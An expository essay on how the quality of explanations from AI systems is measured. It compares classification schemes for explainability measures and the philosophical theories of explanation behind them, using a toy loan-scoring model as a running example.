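# Measures of explainability in AI and the theories of explanation behind them

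## What is being measured when explainability is measured

Explainable AI (XAI) is research that tries to make the workings of AI systems understandable to people. MYCIN, a program from the early 1970s that diagnosed bloodstream infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Because the program consisted of rules, the list was a fair account of what it had done. A modern neural network contains millions or billions of numerical weights instead of such rules, and a doctor would learn nothing about the patient by reading them. Researchers therefore write a second procedure that takes the network or one of its outputs and produces something a person can read, such as a coloured overlay on a photograph or a short rule.

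Many procedures for explaining a model's output now exist, and two of them can give conflicting accounts of the same output. A common way to judge between them is to show readers a few examples that look right. The alternative is to score the quality of an explanation numerically. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications that together propose more than 400 new measures of explanation quality, excluding those that need human participants.

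In the United States, a creditor who turns down a loan application must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the creditor scored. The regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the requirement stands. If a neural network did the scoring, the lender needs a method for finding the reasons and a way to tell whether the method found the right ones. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses loan denial notices as its test case.

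### Terms, and a model small enough to check by hand

Explainability is hard to measure partly because researchers define "explanation" differently. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) collects definitions of "explanation" and "interpretation" from a dozen works. One defines an explanation as an assignment of causal responsibility, another as a simplified approximation of the model, and a third as the set of input features that contributed to a decision. A score for "explanation quality" would mean something different under each definition.

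As a remedy, Dembinsky and colleagues borrow two terms from philosophy. The *explanandum* is the thing to be explained, usually a model or one of its outputs. The *explanans* (plural *explanantia*) is the information offered to explain it. "Explanation" is the process that leads from the explanandum to the explanans, and "interpretation" is the meaning a person assigns to the result. In their example, a network classifies a photograph, and the classification is the explanandum. An algorithm called Grad-CAM carries out the explanation, and the resulting heatmap, which shows the decisive regions in colour, is the explanans. Most measures score the explanans, here the heatmap, even when the researcher wants to judge the algorithm.

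A toy model helps to keep these apart. A bank scores loan applicants on three yes-or-no inputs: stable income (I), low debt (D) and a clean payment history (H), each 1 if the applicant has it and 0 if not. The score is

s = 0.1 + 0.4·I + 0.3·max(D, H)

and the bank approves the loan if s ≥ 0.5. The term max(D, H) is the larger of the two values, so an applicant with either low debt or a clean history gets the 0.3, and having both adds nothing. Anna has everything (1, 1, 1), scores 0.8 and gets her loan. Ben has low debt but neither a stable income nor a clean history (0, 1, 0), so he scores 0.4 and the bank refuses him. Anna's approval is one explanandum and Ben's refusal another. The whole formula is a third, for anyone who wants to know how the bank decides in general.

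### Five kinds of explanans

Dembinsky and colleagues sort explanantia into five kinds. The right-hand column below gives one candidate of each kind for the loan model, though some may turn out to be poor.

| Kind | What the reader gets | A candidate for Anna or Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A number for each input feature, for its part in the output | Anna: income 0.4, low debt 0.15, clean history 0.15 |
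| Example | Another input to compare with: a typical case, or a counterfactual, which is a changed input that gets a different decision | Ben: with a stable income and everything else the same, he would have got the loan |
| Concept | A notion that people use, matched to something inside the model | Anna: "careful with credit" is present and adds 0.3 |
| Surrogate | A simple model that imitates the original | Anna and Ben: approve applicants with a stable income, refuse all others |
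| Natural-language text | A written reason | Ben: "We refused the loan because you have no stable income and a flawed payment history." |

Anna's attributions divide the 0.7 by which her score exceeds that of an applicant with none of the three features. Income gets 0.4, and the other two features split the remaining 0.3 equally. The equal split follows from a convention called the Shapley value, which is the average amount a feature raises the score when the features are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. Other conventions would divide the 0.7 differently.

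The concept in the table is easy to find because the formula computes max(D, H) as a step toward the score, so a person only has to name it. In a neural network, researchers have to extract concepts from the activity of intermediate layers, and it is an open question how often anything there deserves a human name. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, are pessimistic, pointing out that removing the neuron that supposedly represents wings in a bird classifier barely changes the classifier's predictions, if at all.

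The formula cannot produce text, so suppose the bank asked a language model to explain the refusal. Dembinsky and colleagues would not count a template that only turns Anna's three numbers into a sentence as a text explanation, because it adds nothing to the attributions. They also warn that the kinds of explanation overlap. For example, LIME, one of the best-known methods, fits a small surrogate model around a single input and then takes feature attributions from it.

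### One property, many measures

A *property* is a quality that an explanans should have, such as brevity. A *measure* is a procedure that turns the property into a number. Papers also call a property a "desideratum" and a measure a "metric". Many switch between property and measure as if naming the property determined how to measure it.

Naming a property does little to determine how it should be measured. Even brevity, which sounds simple, has many measures. Dembinsky and colleagues found 51 publications with ways to measure the size of an explanans, including the file size in bytes, the depth of a decision tree, the number of rules, the number of features whose attribution exceeds some threshold, and the entropy of the attributions (how evenly they spread over the features). Their review sorts its 400-odd measures under only seven properties, but unevenly. Efficiency, for example, has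 a single family of measures, which time how long the explanans takes to compute.

With brevity the choice rarely matters much. With *fidelity*, the property of reflecting what the model really does (many papers say "faithfulness"), it can decide which explanation wins. Shanklin and colleagues construct a case to prove it. A model has four input features, and there are three rival attributions, here called A, B and C, for one and the same output. Three published measures of fidelity score them:

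- Infidelity compares the change in the model's score that the attributions predict, when something alters the input, with the change that actually occurs, and averages the squared error. Low is good.
- Sufficiency is the drop in the score when only the top-ranked features remain, here the top two. Low is good.
- Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score when those top features are the ones to go. High is good.

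| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A has a perfect infidelity score but ranks last on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. B ranks first on sufficiency, and C ranks first on comprehensiveness. The rankings differ even though the calculations are correct and all three measures carry the same label.

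Results on real models suggest that the constructed case does not exaggerate how much measures can disagree. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compares two pass/fail measures of the fidelity of language models' written explanations. On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, the two measures gave opposite results in 48% of cases, averaged over four models.

Shanklin and colleagues separate three possible sources of the differences between published measures of fidelity. People may have rival ideas of what fidelity is. They may share an idea that is too general to compute, and fill in the details differently. Or they may agree on the exact quantity but estimate it with different errors. The paper argues that the differences come mostly from how people fill in the details, because an explanans does not by itself determine what is being claimed. Anna's 0.4, 0.15 and 0.15,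 for example, can be read in three ways: as a forecast of how far the score would fall without each feature, as a ranking of the features, or only as a guide to which features belong on a short list. These are different claims about the bank's formula, so each needs its own test.

That seems right for attributions and selected sets of features, the only cases the argument covers. But some of the disagreement is probably noise. *DocXEval* (2026), which compared explanation methods on models that process documents, found that infidelity neither correlated with the other fidelity measures nor reliably distinguished between the methods. Infidelity may measure something different from the others, or it may just be a bad measure, and the lack of correlation alone can't show which.

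### The missing answer key

Researchers in other parts of machine learning settle such disputes by comparing outputs with known correct answers. For example, people label ten thousand photographs, and the classifier that gets more labels right is judged better. Explanations generally can't be tested this way, because people who label a photograph "horse" can't also supply the correct reason the network answered "horse". *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that if someone had the true explanation of a model to check against, that would already be a good explanation, and nobody would need a method for producing one.

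Freiesleben and König complain that researchers formally define a property, build a method that optimises it, and then compare that method with others designed for something else, so the new method tends to score better.

The other common substitute is looking. In 2017 it emerged that an image classifier had learned to recognise horse pictures by a copyright tag that happened to appear on them. Suppose a heatmap method runs on a network that may or may not have this fault. Dembinsky and colleagues set out the four combinations of a working or faulty model with a working or faulty method, and for the horse they come out like this:

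| | The method reports what the network used | The method fails |
|---|---|---|
| **The network used the horse** | Colour on the horse. All is well, and it looks well. | Colour on the tag, say. A sound network looks broken. |
| **The network used the tag** | Colour on the tag. The picture looks wrong because the network is wrong, and the method has exposed the fault. | Colour on the horse. The picture looks right, and a broken network passes. |

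A person looking at the heatmap sees only where the colour is. If it is on the tag, either the network relies on the tag and needs retraining, or the heatmap is wrong and the method should be discarded. If it is on the horse, either the network relies on the horse, or it relies on the tag and the heatmap is wrong, though the viewer is unlikely to suspect a problem. Dembinsky and colleagues consider this last case the more serious danger, because the heatmap strengthens trust in a flawed model.

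A broken method could plausibly colour the horse. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a method that coloured the centre of every image would highlight many horses while carrying no information about any network.

As a substitute for the missing answer key, experts can outline the horse by hand, and a measure can then score how far the heatmap overlaps with the outline. Comparison with reference answers, some annotated by people and some built artificially, is the most popular family of measures in the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, with 119 publications. But the outline depends only on the photograph, so a heatmap that correctly highlights the tag would score badly. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) makes this objection for text, arguing that expert annotations are independent of the model and that a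 model can be wrong while its explanation is correct.

The outline does capture *plausibility*, the degree to which an explanans agrees with what people expect. Plausibility is worth having because people may reject a correct explanation that seems like nonsense to them. But it differs from fidelity, and Freiesleben and König express the difference by distinguishing a justification, which gives good reasons for a decision, from an explanation, which gives the actual reasons. The text for Ben cites his lack of a stable income and his flawed payment history, which any loan officer would accept as grounds for refusal. The formula shows whether these factors are what brought his score to 0.4.

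When there is no known correct explanation to compare against, researchers can test fidelity by changing the input and measuring how the output changes. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) accepts a heatmap only if deleting the region it highlights changes the detector's score more than deleting the region highlighted by the best trivial control, and the statistical interval for the difference stays above zero. Researchers can also test the explanation method on a model simple enough that its workings are already known.

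The loan formula is such a model, but even here the key doesn't settle which feature should get credit for Anna's 0.3. Either her low debt or her clean history would have been enough on its own. One could credit each with half, as the attribution in the table does. One could also credit neither, since taking away either one alone leaves her at 0.8, or credit the two together as "careful with credit". Knowing the full formula does not settle which of these to choose. *Position* (2024) raises the general problem as an objection to reference explanations, since some decisions have several equally valid explanations. Choosing among them requires a view of what makes something an explanation, and there are many such views. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) counts four approaches in the philosophy of science alone, which treat explanation as logical deduction,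 as causal reasoning about mechanisms, as statistical inference, or as something relative to the people and purposes involved.

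## Classifications by evaluator, property and access to the model

Most surveys sort measures of explanation quality by whether they need participants, which property they target, and how much access to the model the evaluator must have. They do this without first defining what an explanation is. Dembinsky and colleagues list thirty such surveys from 2019 to early 2025, including one by Pawlicki and colleagues that counts 86 measures for cybersecurity alone.

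The schemes are easier to compare if we place the same measure, the deletion test, in each of them. This test appeared in the four-feature example as comprehensiveness, the drop in score when the top-ranked features are removed. Anna's attribution ranks income first, and removing income lowers her score from 0.8 to 0.4, so she loses the loan.

### Sorting by who does the judging

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced the best-known scheme. At the time, researchers tended to argue for interpretability in one of two ways. Some showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as rule lists, and then built algorithms to find the best model in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought both approaches relied largely on researchers recognizing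 interpretability when they saw it, and proposed three levels of evaluation instead.

*Application-grounded* measures come from the intended users doing their real task, or a shortened version of it. If the system helps doctors to diagnose patients, the researcher scores the diagnoses that doctors make with it. At the bank, loan officers could review past refusals with and without the explanans, and the researcher would count how many wrongful refusals they caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a comparison with explanations that people have written for the same task.

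*Human-grounded* measures come from simpler experiments, usually with lay people, who are cheaper and easier to find than doctors. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanans and an input (forward simulation), or work out what would change the output when they are given that as well. Ideally the result depends only on the explanation and not on whether the model is right, since a participant who correctly predicts a bad decision has still understood the model.

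*Functionally grounded* measures use a formula instead of human participants. For example, the depth of a decision tree can serve as a proxy for how hard people find it to follow. The deletion test is also functionally grounded.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally grounded measures most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or the proxy, though they say these measures may also suit immature methods and cases where experiments would be unethical. For example, a researcher who claims an advantage because her model uses fewer features than a rival's is assuming that someone has shown that fewer features help.

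Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a large table for finding out which proxies work for which applications, with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns. One cell might record how well a shallow decision tree helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. With enough cells filled, researchers could use statistics to look for factors that make tasks need similar explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim concede that filling the table would be expensive, because every cell requires an experiment in a real application.

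In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. About one in five evaluated the method with users, while one in three relied only on a few illustrative examples to evaluate it.

That record looks worse for some measures than for others, because "functionally grounded" covers both proxies for human understanding and tests of the model. Tree depth is a proxy for how easily people understand a model, and without experiments nobody knows how good a proxy it is. The deletion test checks an explanation against the model itself. Loan officers cannot tell from reading Anna's attribution whether the formula used her income, and recruiting more of them would not help. Nauta and colleagues also cite researchers who argue that user studies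 favour simple explanations close to what people expect over methods that follow the network more closely. Functionally grounded tests are therefore not a poor substitute for user studies when measuring fidelity.

Some surveys use only two classes. Speith and Langer (2023) report in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that Vilone and Longo divide measures into objective and human-centred ones, and that Bibal and Frénay make the same division but call the classes heuristic-based and user-based. This scheme is simpler, but it groups tests with online volunteers who guess at a toy model together with tests with doctors who are treating patients.

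Speith and Langer object to all these schemes because they sort measures by features of the measures themselves, and so may neglect why people want explanations, such as to learn whether a decision was fair or who is responsible for it. A researcher could use measures from all three of Doshi-Velez and Kim's levels and still not know whether an explanation method serves such goals or, if it doesn't, why.

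Their alternative follows the steps by which an explanation is supposed to work. A method supplies information, the information helps someone to understand the system, and the understanding helps to satisfy some goal. Each measure targets one of these steps. The new scheme can be crossed with Vilone and Longo's division, and Speith and Langer sort published measures into the resulting six cells. Some of their entries are:

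| Step | Objective measures | Human-centred measures |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Fidelity; stability when the input changes slightly | Questionnaires about satisfaction with the explanation |
| Understanding | Size of the model | Questions about how the system works; predicting its outputs |
| Goals | None found | Trust; success at debugging; joint performance of person and machine |

The deletion test goes in the top left cell, far from the goals. Attributions that score perfectly on it may still confuse the applicant.

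Measuring the goals directly can also mislead. A polished refusal letter could raise Ben's trust in the bank merely because it looks like a justification, and it would then count as a success in a study that measured only trust. Asking people whether they understood is also unreliable, because some will strongly agree that they did and then get the follow-up questions wrong.

The objection is only partly fair to Doshi-Velez and Kim. They define application-grounded evaluation by the end task, and one of their examples of success is less discrimination, which is the sort of goal Speith and Langer have in mind. The newer scheme is mainly useful for diagnosing failures. If loan officers with an explanans catch no more wrongful refusals than loan officers without one, the explanans may have been false, the officers may have misunderstood it, or they may have understood it and found it no help.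 A researcher who measured all three steps could tell which. Speith and Langer present their scheme as an addition to the older ones.

### Sorting by property

Many surveys sort measures by property, because a list sorted by who takes part is of little use to, for example, a bank that wants to know whether its explanations are true or short enough to read. *Evaluating the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations* (Zhou, Gandomi and colleagues, 2021) uses an earlier survey's division of explainability into interpretability and fidelity. Interpretability consists of clarity (the explanans is unambiguous), parsimony (it is simple and compact) and broadness (it applies generally). Fidelity consists of soundness (the explanans is correct) and completeness (it describes the entire workings of the model).

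The loan model shows why soundness and completeness need separate names. The letter to Ben gave his lack of a stable income and his flawed payment history as the reasons for the decision. But because he has low debt, a clean history would not have raised his score. The second reason is therefore false, so the letter is unsound.

The surrogate from the earlier table, "approve applicants with a stable income, refuse all others", has the opposite fault. It matches the bank's decision for all eight possible applicants, because those with a stable income score at least 0.5 and those without one score at most 0.4. But it doesn't show that the bank also considers debt and payment history.

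Sorting by property also shows which properties are seldom tested for each type of explanation. Zhou and colleagues found that researchers mostly test surrogates and examples for parsimony, and attributions for soundness. A typical paper on rule lists may therefore show that the list is short, while a typical paper on attributions gives some evidence of whether they are correct, so the two results are hardly comparable.

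Nauta and colleagues use a finer division, into twelve properties whose names all begin with "Co", and so call them the Co-12.

| Group | Property | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | Whether the explanans is true of the model |
| Content | Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour it covers |
| Content | Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanantia |
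| Content | Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanantia |
| Content | Contrastivity | Whether it answers "why not?" or "what if?" |
| Content | Covariate complexity | Whether it uses features that people understand, in simple combinations |
| Presentation | Compactness | Its size |
| Presentation | Composition | Its format and organisation |
| Presentation | Confidence | Whether it comes with accurate information about certainty |
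| User | Context | Its relevance to a particular user's needs |
| User | Coherence | Its agreement with what the user already believes |
| User | Controllability | Whether the user can interact with it |

Coherence is another name for plausibility. Nauta and colleagues also divide completeness into output-completeness, which is how fully the explanans accounts for the model's outputs, and reasoning-completeness, which is how fully it describes the model's internal workings. If the bank's approvals and refusals count as the outputs, the income rule has perfect output-completeness but poor reasoning-completeness.

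Researchers who have a list of properties are tempted to pursue them one at a time. Dembinsky and colleagues describe how this could produce useless explanations. For example, a heatmap that colours the entire photograph is complete, since it includes every region the network used. A method that names the same concept for every input scores as well as possible on consistency, continuity and brevity.

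Properties are also hard to separate from procedures. Quantus, a software toolkit by Hedström and colleagues (2023), offers 27 measures for feature attributions in six categories. Three of the categories, faithfulness, robustness and complexity, are properties. The other three group measures by how they work. Localisation measures compare the attribution with the region where people would expect it, randomisation measures randomise something such as the model's weights, and axiomatic measures check a formal requirement. A measure that randomises the weights to test whether an attribution depends on the model could reasonably go under faithfulness or randomisation.

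### Sorting by property, kind of explanans and access at once

Dembinsky and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their scheme, VXAI, by sorting every measure separately by property, by kind of explanans, and by how far the evaluator has to interfere with the model or its data. They went through 1,459 papers, screened 866 of them in full, and included 362 in the review. Only 6 of the 362 came directly from the database search, which served mainly to find earlier surveys. Most of the rest came from following references, because researchers usually introduce a measure in a paper about a new explanation method and have no common vocabulary for measures.

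Dembinsky and colleagues last searched databases in January 2025. They followed up the references in the papers they found but did not look for later papers that cited them. The newest measures are therefore the most likely to be missing, even though the journal version of the review appeared in January 2026.

They merged the 400-odd measures into 41 groups of similar procedures, after discarding four that they considered flawed or irrelevant to any property. The groups serve seven properties. Fidelity, plausibility and parsimony (brevity) are already familiar. The other four are:

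- *Coverage*: there is an explanans for every explanandum.
- *Continuity*: similar explananda get similar explanantia, even when someone tries to manipulate the result.
- *Consistency*: running the method again on the same explanandum gives the same explanans.
- *Efficiency*: the method is quick and works on many kinds of model.

The five kinds of explanans are the attributions, examples, concepts, surrogates and texts of the previous section. The third way of sorting, which Dembinsky and colleagues call contextuality, has five levels:

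| Level | What the evaluator does | Groups of measures | Example from the loan model |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Explanans-centric | Examines the explanans and the input, never the model | 13 | Count the features in Anna's attribution |
| II. Model observation | Also reads the model's outputs or internal activity | 13 | Count how often the income rule reaches the bank's decision |
| III. Input intervention | Changes the input and runs the model again | 7 | Delete Anna's income and see how far her score falls |
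| IV. Model intervention | Retrains the model or scrambles its weights | 6 | Put random numbers in the formula and see whether the attribution changes |
| V. A priori constrained | Uses special data or a specially chosen model | 2 | Try the attribution method on the formula because its workings are known |

These levels matter in practice because people have different access to a model. Ben's lawyer has only Ben's application and the refusal letter, and so is limited to level I. An auditor who can submit invented applications can reach level III, and only someone with control over the model can reach level IV.

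At levels I to III, the evaluator scores a particular explanans for the model in use, while at levels IV and V the evaluator tests the explanation method under altered or artificial conditions. For example, if the bank scrambles its formula and Anna's attribution stays the same, the method evidently ignores the formula and nobody should rely on it. If the attribution changes, the method passes this test, but its attribution for Anna may still be wrong.

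Fidelity is the most common target in the collection, with 18 of the 41 groups addressing it directly and 3 more in part. Plausibility has 12 groups, while coverage and consistency have only 2 each. These counts reflect the variety of procedures more than the effort spent on a property or the success in measuring it. The deletion test and its many variants form one group with 75 publications, while eight other groups have only one each. Dembinsky and colleagues also point out that one strong measure may capture a property better than several weak ones.

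The property being measured limits the levels at which an evaluator can work. Measures of parsimony and plausibility are almost entirely at levels I and II. Measuring continuity always requires an intervention, because the evaluator has to change something to see whether similar inputs get similar explanantia. Measures of fidelity occur at all five levels, but a measure at level I can give only indirect evidence of fidelity. Without consulting the model, an evaluator might become suspicious because every applicant gets the same explanation, but could not confirm that any explanation is right.

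The coverage of different kinds of explanans is just as uneven. Dembinsky and colleagues found 25 usable groups of measures for attributions, but only two with direct support in the literature for written explanations. One of these two tests whether similar inputs get similar texts. They think 15 more groups could be adapted to text, but none of the papers they collected reported doing so. This gap is awkward because language models now produce written explanations of their own behavior.

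### Where the deletion test ends up

The deletion test has a place in every scheme, but the label it gets varies:

| Scheme | Place of the deletion test | What a reader learns from the label |
|---|---|---|
| Three levels of evaluation | Functionally grounded | It needs no participants |
| Objective or human-centred | Objective | It needs no participants |
| Information, understanding, goals | Objective measure of information | A good score does not establish that anyone understood |
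| Interpretability and fidelity, subdivided | Soundness | It tests whether the explanans is correct |
| Co-12 | Correctness | It tests whether the explanans is correct |
| Quantus | Faithfulness | It tests fidelity to the model |
| VXAI | Fidelity, level III, for attributions and concepts | It tests fidelity, and the evaluator must be able to run the model on altered inputs |

A small change to a deletion test changes its classification in some schemes but not in others. Suppose an explanans for Anna names only her income. Deleting income lowers her score by 0.4, so the explanans has identified a feature that matters. If income is kept and every other feature is deleted, her score falls from 0.8 to 0.5, so the explanans has missed 0.3 of it. Dembinsky and colleagues explain that a test measures correctness if it deletes the highest-ranked features first, and completeness if it starts with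 the lowest-ranked. Zhou and Nauta treat these as separate properties in their schemes, while VXAI classes both as fidelity and puts both versions of the test in the same group.

Dembinsky and colleagues merge the two properties because they find them hard to evaluate in isolation, and because an explanans misrepresents the model whether it omits important features or includes irrelevant ones. This is a good reason to require both properties but a weaker one for giving them a single name, since their own account of the deletion test shows how to check each in turn. A reader told only that an explanation did well on "fidelity" cannot tell whether it might omit important features.

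None of the labels specifies how a feature is deleted. Evaluators have replaced deleted features with zeros, averages, random noise or values from other inputs, and Dembinsky and colleagues warn that the replacement used can change the results considerably. The choice matters even in the loan model, where setting Anna's income to 0 makes the bank treat her as having no stable income, rather than as someone whose income is hidden.

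### One name, several measures

Measures are harder to classify because their names are used inconsistently. In the four-feature example, *sufficiency* was a drop in score, so a low value was good. Dembinsky and colleagues use the same name for a group of tests on concepts. In one of these tests, the evaluator collects all the inputs that share an explanans and computes what fraction of them get the same output, so a high value is good.

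*Completeness* is even more confusing, because it has two meanings. For Zhou and colleagues, it means that the explanans describes the whole working of the model. It also names a check that attributions add up to the difference between the model's score for the input and its score for some baseline. Essentially the same check is also called Summation-to-Delta. Anna's attribution passes it when the baseline is an applicant with none of the three features. But you can't tell from its three numbers that low debt and a clean history can replace each other, so the attribution is complete in the second sense but not the first.

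The word "sensitivity" appears to have caused at least one mix-up. Zhou and colleagues use it for how much an explanans changes when the input changes insignificantly. *Sensitivity-n*, which they classify under soundness, is related to the deletion test. It checks whether the attributions of any n features add up to the change in output when those features are removed. Speith and Langer's table lists sensitivity-n as an example of sensitivity to randomising the model's parameters, although the test removes input features and doesn't change the parameters.

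Properties also have inconsistent names. The property that Nauta and colleagues call "continuity" is called "robustness" in Quantus and "stability" in several other surveys. Dembinsky and colleagues chose "continuity" partly to avoid confusion with the robustness of the model itself. Some authors extend "stability" to include getting the same explanans when the method runs twice, which Dembinsky and colleagues call "consistency".

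The surveys disagree about what consistency requires, as well as about terminology. Nauta and colleagues include the requirement that two models with the same outputs for all inputs should get the same explanations, at least from methods that see only inputs and outputs. Dembinsky and colleagues reject any general requirement that different models get the same explanation, because two models can reach the same output by different reasoning. The bank's formula and the income rule are such a pair if only approvals and refusals count as outputs. A method that sees only the inputs and these decisions cannot tell the two models apart and will explain both the same way, which satisfies Nauta's requirement. But its explanation cannot be a full account of both, because only the formula uses debt and payment history.

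## The classification by theory of explanation

The bank's formula and the income rule need different explanations if explaining a refusal means tracing how the inputs produced it. If explaining means naming what would have turned the refusal into an approval, the same explanation works for both, because a stable income would have done so in each case.

In *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021) classify measures by the philosophical theory of explanation that supports each one. They began with the papers that Zhou and colleagues had cited and added more from keyword searches. They assume that explainability has several definitions and that each may need its own measures, and they see this assumption as the main difference between their survey and Zhou's.

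### The deductive-nomological model

The theories in the survey are successors to the *deductive-nomological* model of explanation ("nomological" means "concerning laws"), which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948 and most philosophers have since given up. In this model, to explain an event is to deduce it from at least one general law and a statement of the conditions at the time. Mattioli (2026), in *The Epistemology of Explainable AI*, illustrates it with an oar that looks bent to somebody in a rowing boat. The laws concern refraction and the optical density of water. The conditions are that the oar is a straight piece of wood and is partly under water. It follows that the oar will look bent.

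The bank's decisions fit this pattern. With the formula as the law and Ben's three inputs as the conditions, it follows that he scores 0.4 and doesn't get the loan. The same is true of any neural network that always gives the same output for the same input, since its weights and the input together entail the output. But deduction isn't enough for an explanation, because a printout of a network's billion weights wouldn't explain its diagnoses.

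Philosophers also found valid deductions that explain nothing. In the best-known example, usually credited to Sylvain Bromberger, someone deduces the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, but the shadow isn't the reason the pole is that tall. Similarly, in the loan model, the bank refuses exactly those applicants who have no stable income. Anyone who knows the formula can deduce from Ben's refusal that he has no stable income, but the refusal doesn't explain why he has none.

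Wesley Salmon pointed out that a deduction can also include irrelevant facts. No man who takes contraceptive pills becomes pregnant, so if John takes them, it follows that he won't become pregnant, but the pills have nothing to do with it. The bank's letter to Ben has the same fault. The bank refuses everyone who has a flawed payment history and no stable income, so Ben's refusal follows from his having both, although his payment history made no difference.

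Laws that give only probabilities were another problem, so Hempel added a second model for them in 1962, in which the explanans makes the event highly probable instead of certain. Mattioli recounts Salmon's reply that improbable events have explanations too.

### Five successors

Sovrano and colleagues take five later theories from an encyclopedia article by G. Randolph Mayes. Because they define explainability as the potential of information to be used for explaining, they define both explanation and "explainable information" under each theory. The two differ whenever an explanation has to suit the person who receives it. The bank's manual may contain everything relevant to why Ben was refused, but a clerk who reads it aloud to him may not explain anything. Sovrano and colleagues consider the distinction unnecessary only under causal realism.

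| Theory | Main author | Explanation | Explainable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal realism | Wesley Salmon | A description of chains of causes and effects | Can fully describe causality |
| Constructive empiricism | Bas van Fraassen | Contrastive information that answers a why-question and lets someone calculate the event's probability from background assumptions | Answers contrastive why-questions |
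| Ordinary language philosophy | Peter Achinstein | An answer to a question of any kind, given in order to produce understanding | Can answer questions about relevant aspects pertinently |
| Cognitive science | John Holland and colleagues | Information that repairs a person's mental model (their inner picture of how something works) after a failed prediction | Can repair mental models |
| Naturalism and scientific realism | Wilfrid Sellars | Part of a repeated process of confirming truths, which makes a whole system of beliefs more coherent | Can increase understanding, for example by answering particular questions |

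To explain Ben's refusal to Salmon's satisfaction, the bank would have to show how the inputs produced his score. The score started at 0.1, income added nothing, low debt added 0.3, and the total fell below the threshold.

In van Fraassen's account, as Mattioli describes it, a why-question consists of a topic, a set of alternatives, and a relation that determines what counts as relevant. Van Fraassen would therefore ask for the contrast before answering. For example, Ben's lack of a stable income explains why he scored 0.4 rather than 0.8, while his low debt explains why he scored 0.4 rather than 0.1.

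For Achinstein, the bank would have to answer Ben's actual question, which may be how to get a loan next year, with the aim of making him understand. For Holland and his co-authors, if Ben mistakenly expected approval because he owes little, the explanation is whatever corrects that expectation. Sellars would care whether the answer makes Ben's beliefs about lending more coherent.

Whether an explanans is judged adequate can depend on the theory of explanation. Anna's attribution gives some credit to each of her three features, so it omits none of them if the aim is to explain what produced her score. But it includes two features too many if the aim is to explain why the bank approved her rather than refusing her, because a stable income alone would have given her a score of 0.5, which was enough to get the loan.

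Naturalism is an odd member of the list. *From Philosophy to Interfaces* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2021), following Mayes, summarises it as rejecting any explanation of natural phenomena that refers to unnatural ones, and as treating explanation as part of confirming a theory. Measures of heatmaps are unlikely to involve unnatural phenomena, so the survey's definition relies on confirmation and coherence, which brings it close to cognitive science.

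### Saying, intending and affecting

Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, group the theories using the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between three kinds of speech act. Someone who tells a skater "the ice is thin" performs all three at once. Uttering a meaningful sentence is a *locutionary* act, using it to warn the skater is an *illocutionary* act, and making the skater turn back is a *perlocutionary* act.

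Sovrano and Vitali classify the theories of Hempel, Salmon and van Fraassen as mainly locutionary, meaning that something is an explanation because of its content. Achinstein's theory is illocutionary, because he makes the intention to explain essential. The theories of Holland and Sellars are perlocutionary, because for them an explanation is whatever has the right effect on the person who receives it.

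This grouping affects how explainability is measured. A researcher can check the content of an explanans against the model, but needs participants to measure its effect. An intention is harder to measure, since a program that prints attributions doesn't intend anything. Sovrano and Vitali replace the intention with a list of basic questions, such as why, how and what for. The more of these a text answers about the relevant aspects of the explanandum, the better it explains.

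*From Philosophy to Interfaces* acknowledges that this removes the need for a model of human intention. It also reports that Achinstein deliberately gave no list of question types and declined to quantify how pertinent an answer is, because what makes something understandable may depend on the interests and background knowledge of the person asking. So the measure takes question-answering from Achinstein but drops the feature that made his theory illocutionary. It scores a text, so in Austin's terms it measures what is said.

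Van Fraassen's place in the classification is also debatable. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) quotes his view that explanation relates a theory, a fact and a context, and the 2021 survey itself calls every theory except causal realism pragmatic. If the right answer depends on who is asking and what alternatives they have in mind, we can't tell from the words alone whether something is an explanation.

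### Carnap's criteria as quantities

The survey also sorts measures by three criteria that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set for *explication*, his term for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. Zoologists, for example, replaced the everyday concept of a fish, which once included whales, with a narrower one. Carnap wanted the new concept to be similar enough to the old one to serve most of the same purposes, exact enough to fit into a clear system of language, and fruitful, meaning that it helps to state many general laws. He also mentioned simplicity, but ranked it below the others.

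Sovrano and colleagues turn the three criteria into things to measure:

- *Similarity* is how many relevant aspects of the explanandum the information covers, and in how much detail.
- *Exactness* is how clear and pertinent the information is, regardless of whether it is true.
- *Fruitfulness* is how much use the information will be in generating explanations. Each theory of explanation may define this differently.

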